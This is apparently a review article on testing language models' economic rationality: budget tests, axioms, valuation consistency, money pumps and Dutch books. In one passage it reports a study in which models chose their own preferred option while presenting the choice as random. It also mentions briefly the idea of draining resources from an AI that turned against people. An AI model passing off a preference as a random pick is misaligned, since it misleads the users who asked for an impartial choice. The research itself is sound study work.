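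The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. An economist multiplies every budget by the same factor e, so that a basket counts as affordable only if it cost at most e times what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP, so purchases that satisfy GARP without any shrinking score 1. When e is 0.9, the agent's budget of 10 counts as 9. The other basket still costs less than that, so the contradiction remains. When e is 0.8, the budget counts as 8, the other basket is no longer strictly cheaper, and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8.

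The money pump index is the total savings the agent passed over, divided by its total spending. In the example, the savings are (10 − 8) + (10 − 8) = 4 and the spending is 20, so the index is 4/20, or 20%. The agent buys each basket at the prices that make it expensive, so a trader with access to both sets of prices could buy each basket for 8 and sell it to the agent for 10. Economists calculate the index from the purchases alone, without making the agent an offer, so it measures what a trader could take in principle.

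GARP matters because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. A set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a language model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same purchases can show that they don't fit a utility function.

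The money pump index and the CCEI can disagree. Suppose an agent buys (6, 4) at prices (1, 1), when (4, 6) would also have cost 10. Later it buys (4, 6) for 16 at prices (1, 2), when (6, 4) would have cost 14. This violates GARP, and the money pump index is 2 out of 26, or about 8%. The CCEI is still 1, because shrinking the budgets by any amount makes (4, 6) unaffordable at prices (1, 1), which removes the violation. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if researchers draw the prices at random from a continuous range. The money pump index avoids this problem but can jump when the agent's purchases change only slightly.

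### Budget tests since GPT-3.5

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first budget test of a GPT model, a test now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds, at exchange rates that changed every round. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to the chooser and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people. They also simulated choosers that divided the points at random, and 99.9% of these violated GARP, so the test was hard to pass by luck.

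The table gives the average CCEI, including for two variations that kept the goods and the exchange rates the same. One stated the rate as points per unit instead of units per point. The other listed 11 ways of dividing the points and asked the model to pick one.

| Chooser and format | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, units per point | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
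| People, units per point | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, points per unit | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher than people in the original format. Both variations lowered people's scores too, but they lowered the model's by more.

Dividing points in proportion to the exchange rates, whatever the goods are, could explain both the high scores and the falls. If a point buys 0.8 units of one good or 0.4 of the other, a chooser following this rule spends 67 points on the first good and 33 on the second. This division maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so the choices satisfy GARP perfectly. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to GPT-3.5's choices for each pair of goods, and the four fits were almost identical, with nearly equal weight on the two goods and a curvature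 close to that of a square root.

People's fitted preferences differed much more between tasks than GPT-3.5's did. This suggests that GPT-3.5 was applying an arithmetic rule to the numbers in the prompt rather than expressing different tastes in each of the four tasks. Such a rule would also break when the prompt states the rates the other way around. Chen and colleagues make a related guess, that the model fell back on familiar answers, such as a 50–50 split, when the format was unfamiliar.

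A test with two goods also cannot detect a chooser that is consistent on every pair of baskets but cycles through three. Chen and colleagues cite a 1958 result by Rose, which implies that with two goods, every cycle contains two choices that directly contradict each other. Andrews recommends richer budget problems for language models, since researchers can collect the models' answers cheaply.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four newer models. In the standard format, the model took the 25 rounds one at a time in a single conversation and wrote its own division of the points. The researchers then tried putting all 25 rounds in one prompt, and listing 21 options in each round. The table gives the average CCEI, with risk before the slash and sharing after it.

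| Model | Standard format | All rounds in one prompt | 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

The two larger models handled every format almost perfectly, while the two small ones still had the weakness that GPT-3.5 showed. The standard format helps a model by letting it read its earlier answers and continue the same pattern. Most pairwise experiments use a separate session for each question, so the model can't see its earlier answers.

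### How assigned roles change the scores

Wang, Yao and colleagues also told the models to act as particular kinds of people, varying gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of the 112 comparisons with the standard condition showed a significant change in the CCEI.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-mini made less consistent choices when its instructions gave it a specialist role. Its average score on the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), where 1 means fully consistent choices, was 0.127 as a biotechnology expert and 0.298 as an economist. In two runs without a specialist role, the average was 0.916 and 0.850. Wen attributes the drop to a conflict between professional priorities and economic consistency.

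Wen's evidence is much weaker. It covers one model and two roles. For comparison, the paper gives a GPT-3.5 score of 0.873 and credits it to Chen and colleagues, but none of their averages in the original format was below 0.997. Wen's scores are also hard to believe. If two baskets contradict each other at a CCEI of 0.127, the agent must have passed up each one when it cost about an eighth as much as the other, or less. A mistake in recording or interpreting the answers could explain this as easily as the agent's role.

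Assigned roles change what models choose. Wang, Yao and colleagues had the same four models play games about sharing, cooperation and risk, and the role significantly changed decisions in 36% of comparisons. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' choices how much they would pay for hotel features such as a better view, a higher floor or club access. A business role raised the amounts sharply, and a student role lowered them. In the student role, two models had negative values for several features, as if they would pay to avoid them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices in that role were so predictable that the researchers could not estimate its values.

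A student and a business traveler can each have a coherent ranking and still book different rooms, so a change of this kind is not an inconsistency. Andrews therefore advises researchers to keep the same role throughout each batch of questions and to test for consistency within that batch.

### Budgets for moral answers

Seror (2025) extended the budget test to ethics in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*. In each of 161 rounds, 39 models answered the same five questions on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions included whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings, and whether it is acceptable to risk harm to a few people to save many. Each round limited which combinations of answers a model could give, just as a budget limits which combinations of goods a shopper can buy. For example, a model might have to agree less with one statement to agree more with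 another, at a rate that changed from round to round.

Some rounds allowed a model to raise two answers together. Studies of ordinary budgets never need such rounds because they assume shoppers want more of everything, but a person's ideal answer to a moral question may be a 2.

Seror listed 100 allowed combinations, drawn at random, in each prompt and had the model pick one, because language models often make arithmetic errors when working out which answers a rule allows. This made a strict GARP test unfair, since a model with perfectly consistent views might not find its preferred combination on the list, and the substitute it chose could create a violation. Seror therefore compared each model with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if its choices were more consistent than those of 95% of the simulated choosers.

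Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level, and two of those also passed at the 1% level. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, so some of the models were not choosing at random. The other 32 were not clearly more consistent than random choice. The seven included a version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, one of the smallest models available.

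The format may have caused some of the failures. A prompt with 100 combinations of five answers contains 500 numbers, and lists of only 11 or 21 options lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and the small models on ordinary budgets. The models' views may also have been weak. Seror's estimates of the ideal answers for the seven models that passed were all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale.

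### Lotteries and the four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person who satisfies four axioms chooses between lotteries as if maximizing expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. The others apply only to lotteries:

- Continuity, which the portfolio tests also covered, requires that any option ranked between two others be exactly as good as some lottery between those two, as Bangkok was for the traveler.
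- Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, never reverses the choice between them. If someone prefers 30 dollars to 20, they must also prefer a 67% chance of 30 dollars to a 67% chance of 20 when the remaining 33% brings 10 dollars either way.

This independence axiom differs from the independence of irrelevant alternatives that Buchanan and Foster tested, which concerns the effect of adding an option to the menu.

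Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms on several families of models. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Example of what the model compares | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 100 dollars today or 105 tomorrow, asked twice with the order swapped | An undecided answer, or a choice that changes with the order |
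| Transitivity | Each pair among a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death | Choices that form a cycle |
| Continuity | 20 dollars for sure, or a lottery between 30 and 10 dollars, as the chance of 30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points | More than one switch between the lottery and the sure amount |
| Independence | Two lotteries, then the same two with a third lottery mixed into both | A reversed choice |

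Violations were widespread. Tak and colleagues show the rate for each axiom only in a chart, but they report that models complied more when they reasoned before answering, across model families and sizes. They considered models without reasoning too inconsistent for economic experiments and used only reasoning models to estimate preferences.

The tests measure something narrower than the names of the axioms suggest. The completeness test is largely a test of position bias, since a model fails it by changing its answer when the options swap places. Buchanan and Foster's study defined completeness as the probability of a valid answer. They note that no model can score exactly 1 at a temperature above zero unless software blocks all other tokens, because every token keeps some probability.

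The example prompts for continuity and independence also instruct the model to maximize its monetary gain. With that goal, the continuity question has a correct answer, because the lottery is worth more than 20 dollars on average once the chance of 30 dollars passes 50%. As with the gambles in Ge and colleagues' experiments, reasoning may therefore help the model calculate better without making its preferences steadier.

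A model's choice can contradict its written reasoning. In a trace that Tak and colleagues print, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters had to choose between 20 and 30 dollars. It reasoned at length that it could not receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the 30 dollars.

The researchers also manipulated emotions, either by telling the model to act angry, joyful, sad or afraid, or by adding a vector for the emotion to its internal activity. Both methods slightly lowered compliance with the axioms, and lowered it more when applied more strongly. Like assigned roles, emotions changed the choices themselves far more than their consistency. Qwen 3 normally took a gamble when its average payoff exceeded the sure amount, but when told to act afraid, it refused nearly every gamble.

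### When two kinds of price question disagree

The budget and lottery tests ask whether a model's choices fit some utility function. Software that shops or books travel for someone may need more than that, namely a dollar value for each option. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models give such values consistently. A model read a description of a person's preferences and answered two kinds of question on that person's behalf:

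- What is the most this person would pay for the item?
- Offer A and offer B each have a listed price. How much would the price of B have to change for the person to be indifferent between them?

The answers should be arithmetically consistent. Suppose flight A costs 300 dollars and flight B costs 350, and by the model's answers the person would pay at most 400 for A and 500 for B. Buying A leaves the person 100 dollars better off, and buying B leaves them 150 better off. The price of B could therefore rise by 50 dollars before they stopped preferring it, so the model's answer should be 50 when it compares the two offers directly. If the answer is 20, the mismatch is 30 dollars, or 9% of the average listed price. If the answer is −10, the direct comparison favors A, while the separate maximum prices favor B.

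Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They wrote three descriptions of a person's preferences for each kind of item and asked each question 15 times, always in a separate prompt. This gave 48 comparisons per model between the two kinds of answer. They also looked for the set of dollar values that best fit all of a model's answers, and measured the typical remaining error.

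| Model | Significant mismatches | Preferred offer reversed | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
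| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The errors are percentages of the listed prices, and for hotels they came to between 104 and 247 dollars per room. The gap between hotels and the other items may be partly due to the study design, because the hotel questions covered only three rooms at three prices each, while the other questions covered 19 flights and 21 apartments.

A model can have a low share of significant mismatches and still be inconsistent. Qwen 3.6 had the lowest share but the largest error on hotels. Its share was probably low because its answers varied more between calls, which makes mismatches harder to distinguish from noise. Reversals are the most serious failures in practice because the question asked determines which offer an agent buys. They were uncommon, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the most, with six in 48 comparisons.

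### Why a model can pass a budget test and fail on prices

A budget test uses the same kind of question in every round, so a model can pass by applying one rule to the numbers, as GPT-3.5 may have done, without attaching any particular value to the goods. Ford and colleagues compared answers to two kinds of question, and a rule that works for one may not work for the other. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' standard format, a model could also see its earlier answers, while Ford and colleagues' models had to reproduce the same values without seeing theirs.

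GARP is also a weaker condition, because it requires only that some utility function fit the choices. Many functions with different dollar values can fit the same choices. Someone who values B at 5 dollars more than A and someone who values it at 500 dollars more may make identical choices on a given set of budgets.

Ford and colleagues also checked whether the amounts a model states add up along a path of options. If a person would pay up to 20 dollars to switch from A to M, and up to 20 more to switch from M to B, then B should be worth 40 dollars more to them than A. Suppose a model gives those two amounts but puts the difference at 25 dollars when it compares A and B directly. A test for cycles would miss this inconsistency, because the model still ranks the options B, M, A, which is not a cycle.

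An agent that actually traded at those prices could lose money without having a preference cycle. It would pay a total of 40 dollars to move from A to M and then to B, and accept 25 dollars to go back to A. It would then have its original item and 15 dollars less. In the experiment, the share of paths with a significant mismatch ranged from 6% for Qwen 3.6 to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the mismatches were smaller than those between the two kinds of question. On four routes that the researchers split into increasing numbers of steps, every model's average error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2.

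Some mismatches might not be mistakes, because the test assumes that an item is worth the same number of dollars however much money the person has left. Someone with a firm limit of 400 dollars might give 400 as the most they would pay for either of two flights, yet pay 50 dollars more for the better one when both are well under the limit. Their stated maximums are then equal and their swap price is 50 dollars, although their preferences are coherent. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their test excludes such cases. They also did not put the questions to people, whose stated prices are known to change with the wording.

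## What a money pump needs besides a cycle

Inconsistent prices or a preference cycle can cost an agent money, but only if several other things are also true. The step from "the model's choices cycle" to "a trader can drain the model" has five premises:

1. The agent prefers each option strongly enough to pay a fee for it.
2. The preferences it states in a survey also govern its trades.
3. Those preferences stay the same from one offer to the next.
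4. The agent does not escape by looking ahead, remembering its earlier trades or refusing.
5. The trader can find the cycle for less than the pump brings in.

Several of these requirements depend on the information available to the model. A model can detect that it is about to buy back something it once owned only if its prompt includes its earlier trades.

### Paying a fee

The basic money pump charges a dollar for every swap. Gustafsson defends the charge by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would still prefer X after paying some amount for it, perhaps a tiny one. Without that assumption, a person could keep swapping around the cycle forever without losing any money.

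*Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* argues that there may be no payment small enough for the agent to accept. If a cent is too much, the trader can offer a lottery in which the agent pays a dollar with a very small probability. But the trader needs a physical process to run the lottery, and some probabilities are too small for any such process to produce. The essay concedes that this probably has no practical consequences, because such an agent is almost indistinguishable from an indifferent one.

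Whether a language model's preference cycle can be exploited depends on how much the model would pay for each swap, which a forced choice does not measure. A model that picks A over B in 20 trials out of 20 might still refuse to pay a cent to swap B for A, for example because it declines any trade that has a fee.

A trader can profit from noisy choices even without a cycle, because a noisy chooser sometimes pays for a swap that gains it nothing. Suppose a model values A, B and C equally, so it has no cycle, and chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule with a noise scale of 1, so that an item worth 1 more than another wins 73% of the time. A trader offers to swap its item for another at a fee worth 0.2. The model accepts with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.2) = 0.45 and loses 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 per offer on average. After 100 offers, it has lost about 9 and holds an item it values no more than the one it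 started with.

The table compares this model with two that have a real cycle and the same noise.

| Chooser | Accepts the next item for free | Accepts it at a fee of 0.2 | Average loss per offer | Average loss per offer with the loop reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Weak cycle | 60% | 55% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Strong cycle | 90% | 88% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Noise alone would cause most of the loss in the weak cycle, so a trader's profit does not prove that the model's preferences are cyclic. Running the same trades in both directions separates the two causes, since only a cycle makes the loss depend on direction. Lowering the temperature also separates them. At a quarter of the noise, the indifferent model loses 0.06 per offer and the weakly cyclic model loses 0.14. With almost no noise, the indifferent model refuses every fee and the cyclic model pays every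 time.

### From a survey answer to a trade

A trader can exploit a cycle in a model's survey answers only if the model also acts on those preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether the outcomes that seven models ranked highly would motivate them. The researchers fitted each model's ranking from forced choices, then gave it a writing task: an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, judged which text was better.

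Essays written for highly ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time on average (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. A wider gap between the two outcomes did not help, and the models wrote no better when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before writing made no difference.

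The models could write better. When the researchers told them to make their best effort, their texts won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. When the sponsor's plans were harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no outcome on offer. So the judges could detect differences in quality, and the promised outcome could affect the writing, but the models' own rankings did not affect it. The researchers did not test the most advanced models available at the time.

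This is good evidence that a model will not work harder for an outcome merely because it ranks that outcome highly. It is weaker evidence about trades, because an offer to swap B and a dollar for A is a forced choice, much more like the survey question than an essay. A model could write equally good essays for pandas and cockroaches and still pay to save the pandas when a trader asks.

Other studies also suggest that models' preferences predict their further choices better than their effort. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent, according to the summary in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

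Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models' preferences can affect choices that are supposed to be random. They asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock tool they could have used to randomize. In most cases, they presented the pick as random.

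In one exploratory experiment in that study, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. This is in some tension with the essay results, though a transfer directly benefits someone, whereas the essay contest offered only a sponsor's promise. Betley and colleagues also note that many of their effects are small.

Preferences can change when another party is involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, first from standard one-shot questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Both weights were larger in the one-shot questions, substantially so for the environment. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings. Haggling over a swap is also strategic, so a cycle in survey answers might disappear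 when the model faces a trader.

A trader should therefore measure preferences under the same kind of prompt as the trade. A model that receives a bare offer in a new session is in nearly the same position as a model in a survey, but an agent halfway through an errand, with a budget and an owner's instruction to spend as little as possible, is in a different position.

### Whether predicting words guarantees a cycle

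Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a trader need not worry about whether a language model has a cycle, because the way such models produce text guarantees one. A model's output reflects how likely each answer is to follow the prompt. Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities fit together, so that its answers about different pairs all come from one distribution over possible rankings. One such distribution is:

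| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A ranks above B with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and B ranks above C and C above A with the same probability. A model that always gives the more likely answer therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Goldstein's trader asks the model whether it would pay a small price to have the option it prefers in each pair, and it agrees each time. If the model samples its answers instead, Goldstein argues, it can be money-pumped as soon as it gives some probability to two different rankings. More training would not help, because a model that predicts text well has to spread its probability over several continuations.

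The same reasoning produces a Dutch book. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and a model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

| Forecast | Probability that the model gives it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answer is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B" it is also 30%, because two of the forecasts give that number and have a combined probability of 0.6. At these prices, the model pays 70 dollars for two bets, one on A and one on B, that pay 100 dollars each, and sells the same kind of bet on "A or B" for 30 dollars. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses 40 dollars. Averaging the three forecasts gives 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up correctly.

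These examples show that uncertainty can produce cycles and Dutch books, not that it must. A model that is unsure only between the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B never cycles, because A comes first in both. A model that always gives the likelier answer never cycles if one ranking has more than half the probability. A Bradley-Terry chooser gives some probability to every possible ranking, but its likelier answers always follow a single ranking, however many options there are. If every way of dividing probability among the six rankings of three options is equally likely, only one in sixteen produces a cycle in the likelier answers.

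The evidence also suggests that next-word predictors don't necessarily have cyclic preferences. Four of the twelve such models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio tests had a perfect score for transitivity. Researchers have to measure whether a given model cycles on a given set of options.

### One ranking per offer or one per session

Goldstein recognizes that the argument applies to models that answer each question separately. In one continuous conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its prompt, so it could in principle make its later answers consistent with them. Goldstein calls the model within a single conversation the agent of the context, as opposed to the agent of the model.

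The Condorcet mixture shows how much this matters. Suppose a model uses the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, each with probability one third, and pays a dollar to trade its item for any item it ranks higher. It starts with C. The trader offers B for C, then A for B, then C for A, and repeats any offer the model refuses.

If the model draws a new ranking for every offer, it accepts two offers in three. The trader earns about 67 dollars from 100 offers and can keep the pump running indefinitely.

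If the model keeps one ranking for the whole session, the pump soon stops.

| Ranking drawn | Swaps accepted | Total paid | Item it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C for B, then B for A | 2 dollars | A |
| B, C, A | C for B | 1 dollar | B |
| C, A, B | none | 0 dollars | C |

The trader earns a dollar on average, but the model has not been exploited, because it ends up with its favorite item and paid only for swaps it considered improvements. If the trader can start a new session and the model then draws a new ranking, however, the trader earns another dollar on average, whichever item the model now holds. The defense therefore depends on who controls when sessions begin.

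A trade history gives the model the information it needs to stay consistent, but the model may not use it. Surveys like Chawla and colleagues', which ask about each pair in a separate prompt, cannot show whether a model would keep one ranking through a series of trades.

Goldstein also sees a use for exploitability in AI safety. If an AI system turned against people, they could take away its resources by repeatedly offering it bad trades, even if it knew what they were doing. Goldstein suggests that short conversations may be safer than long ones because a model's preferences could become stable in a long conversation. The proposal would fail against a system that keeps its own records, as many agents already do.

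### Looking ahead

An agent that knows every offer in advance can avoid the standard pump. Gustafsson describes an agent that holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader will offer C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B and a dollar. The agent reasons backward. It would accept the final offer, since it prefers A minus a dollar to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A minus a dollar, while refusing would leave it with C, which it prefers. So it trades A for C, refuses the second offer, and pays nothing.

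Gustafsson's answer is a different sequence, the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again holds A.

1. The trader offers to go away for a dollar, leaving the agent with A.
2. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A.
3. If the agent refuses again, the trader offers C for A.

The agent would take C at the last offer, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first is then a choice between A minus a dollar and B, and the agent pays the dollar. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but it correctly predicts that it would accept a later one if it refused the first.

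Looking ahead now causes the loss. An agent that judged each offer separately would refuse to pay a dollar for what it already has, refuse B because it prefers A, and accept C for free.

| How the agent decides | Result of the standard pump | Result of the Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer by itself | A, one dollar poorer | C, no payment |
| Reasons backward from the last offer | C, no payment | A, one dollar poorer |
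| Plans to refuse everything and does so | A, no payment | A, no payment |

To profit, a trader therefore has to know how the agent decides. A model that receives one offer per session belongs in the first row, because it cannot reason about offers it has not seen. So does a model that sees only its past trades, unless it notices the loop and stops. Only a model that knows the schedule of offers can reason backward.

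Gustafsson requires the agent to know which trades are coming, because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. He aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and his argument does not assume that anyone is likely to face a money pump. The practical risk to language models comes mainly from cases where the trader knows what is coming and the model does not.

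### Sticking to a plan

The last row of the table describes what philosophers call resolute choice, which means following a plan even when one would now choose differently without it. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all as defenses of cyclic preferences:

- If the agent sticks to the plan although it prefers to deviate, it acts against its own preferences at the moment of choice.
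- If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes only by giving up the cycle, which concedes that the cycle was the problem.
- If adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate, it has an extra option that the original sequence of offers did not include.
- If it has a second-order preference for keeping to its plans, that preference belongs among its ordinary preferences from the start.
- If it cares for its own sake about keeping to a plan or not being pumped, it is letting a sunk cost influence its choice.
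- If it follows the plan only when it has no preference for deviating, a strict cycle will still make it deviate.

These replies matter for the question of whether cyclic preferences can be rational, but much less for a company that wants to stop its purchasing agent from losing money. The company can write software that blocks any trade that would return an item the agent has already owned, and the block works even if refusing the trade is irrational by the agent's own preferences.

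*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz, 2014) argues that a trader can exploit a competent agent only if the agent decides on offers one at a time instead of choosing among whole packages of offers. Foresight is not enough if the agent still makes each decision separately, as the Upfront Money Pump illustrates. On this view, money pumps give a reason to avoid cyclic preferences only to an agent that is going to decide piece by piece. People often find it difficult to decide everything together because they may be unable to commit their future selves.

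A language model can easily treat a series of offers as one decision when all the offers are in one prompt and it can answer them together. It would then have no reason to choose the combination of answers that leaves it with A minus a dollar, since another combination leaves it with A. When the offers arrive one by one, the model still decides on each one separately, even if it can see the complete history.

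### What a loss shows about the preferences

An agent may end up with less than it could have had because it did not know which offers were coming or because it reasoned badly, rather than because of its preferences. No theorem establishes that the preferences caused the loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes which preferences amount to maximizing expected utility, but it is not about trades or losses. Money-pump arguments connect preferences to losses, but they need additional assumptions that may be false of a particular agent.

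An agent can also lose money without having a cycle if it has no settled preference between some options. For example, someone may be unable to choose between a piano and a motorcycle, even when a dollar is added to either one. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would decide the matter. This person might trade the piano for the motorcycle, then pay a dollar to trade back, without either trade going against their preferences.

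Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing because the person could just as reasonably have refused the second trade. The trader would then have made no profit and would hold a piano instead of a motorcycle.

An agent can avoid this loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance, this rule never requires it to act against any of those preferences. An agent with a strict cycle can follow the rule too, but it may have to act against a preference. In the standard pump, it would trade A for C and then refuse to trade C for B, because B is worse than the A it gave up, even though it prefers B to C.

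The rule requires a record of past options, so a model without memory cannot follow it. Language models may often lack a preference between two options. The models that Mahajan and colleagues tested often abstained when the prompt allowed it, so a cycle in forced choices may not reflect real preferences that a trader could exploit. An agent that can decline trades may keep what it has.

### The cost of finding a cycle

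The trader has to know which options form a cycle, and in which direction. At a tenth of a cent per answer, a survey of 50 outcomes as thorough as Trhlik and colleagues' would cost $24.50. In the fee example, if one unit of value is a dollar, the trader earns about 11 cents per offer from the weak cycle and needs about 220 offers to recover that cost. With the strong cycle, the trader would need about 140 offers.

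The search will also turn up false cycles. Fifty options form 19,600 triples, so even if chance produced a majority cycle in only 1% of them, the trader would find 196 false cycles. Trading on one could still make money from noise in the model's choices, but the trader could have done that without a survey.

A trader who cannot question the target directly can look for cycles in another copy of the same model. But the target has its own instructions, tools and history, and Trhlik and colleagues found that a change of task alone can change a model's choices. A cycle found in the copy may therefore not exist in the target.

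To run a three-item loop, the trader also has to own the two items that the agent does not, and if the agent stops partway, the trader is left with whatever the agent gave up. Gustafsson similarly notes that when a pump leaves the agent free to choose among three items, the exploiter may have to give up something to collect the fee. Pumps therefore suit items that have about the same resale value but that the agent ranks in a circle. If B sells for ten dollars more than C, a trader who gives the agent B in exchange for C and a one-dollar fee loses nine dollars unless the agent completes the loop.

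Ordinary overcharging avoids these costs. In Ford and colleagues' study, the inconsistencies in models' valuations of hotel rooms were typically more than 100 dollars per room. A seller who could add 20 dollars of that to the price would earn as much extra from one booking as a pump with a 20-cent fee would earn from 100 accepted trades.

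## Trades and bets built against language models

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs a money pump on a language model, in which a trader offers a series of swaps around a preference cycle and the model accepts or refuses each one. Researchers have instead calculated what a trader could win from a model's answers, and most of these calculations concern probabilities rather than preferences.

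The closest work on pumps is a 2025 book chapter by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*. According to Andrews, they observe that a trader can exploit a language model's incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and its intransitive preferences with money pumps. The chapter's subtitle proposes to fix these weaknesses "through rationality", and Andrews and Sarkar (2026) list it among proposed repairs in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. The observation concerns trades that someone could construct from a model's answers, and it does not establish that a model would accept them in sequence. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, which searched for cycles, does not establish this either, because it never offered the model a swap.

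### Turning stated probabilities into a sure profit

To build a Dutch book, a trader treats a stated probability as a price. If a model gives an event a 60% chance, a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens should be worth 60 cents to it, so the model should be willing to buy the ticket for 60 cents or less and sell it for 60 cents or more. The trader looks for a combination of purchases and sales whose payouts cancel and whose prices leave a profit.

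In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for such tickets in models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. The table shows answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received each question in a separate chat. The last column gives the guaranteed profit from trading one ticket of each kind.

| Pair of events | Stated probabilities | What the trader does | Sure profit |
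|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election; someone who is not a Democrat wins it | 50% and 55% | Sells the model both tickets | 5 cents |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026; it controls at least 75% | 60% and 80% | Buys the 70% ticket, sells the 75% ticket | 20 cents |
| Direct conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people before 2027; the death toll reaches four figures | 3% and 10% | Buys the cheaper ticket, sells the dearer one | 7 cents |

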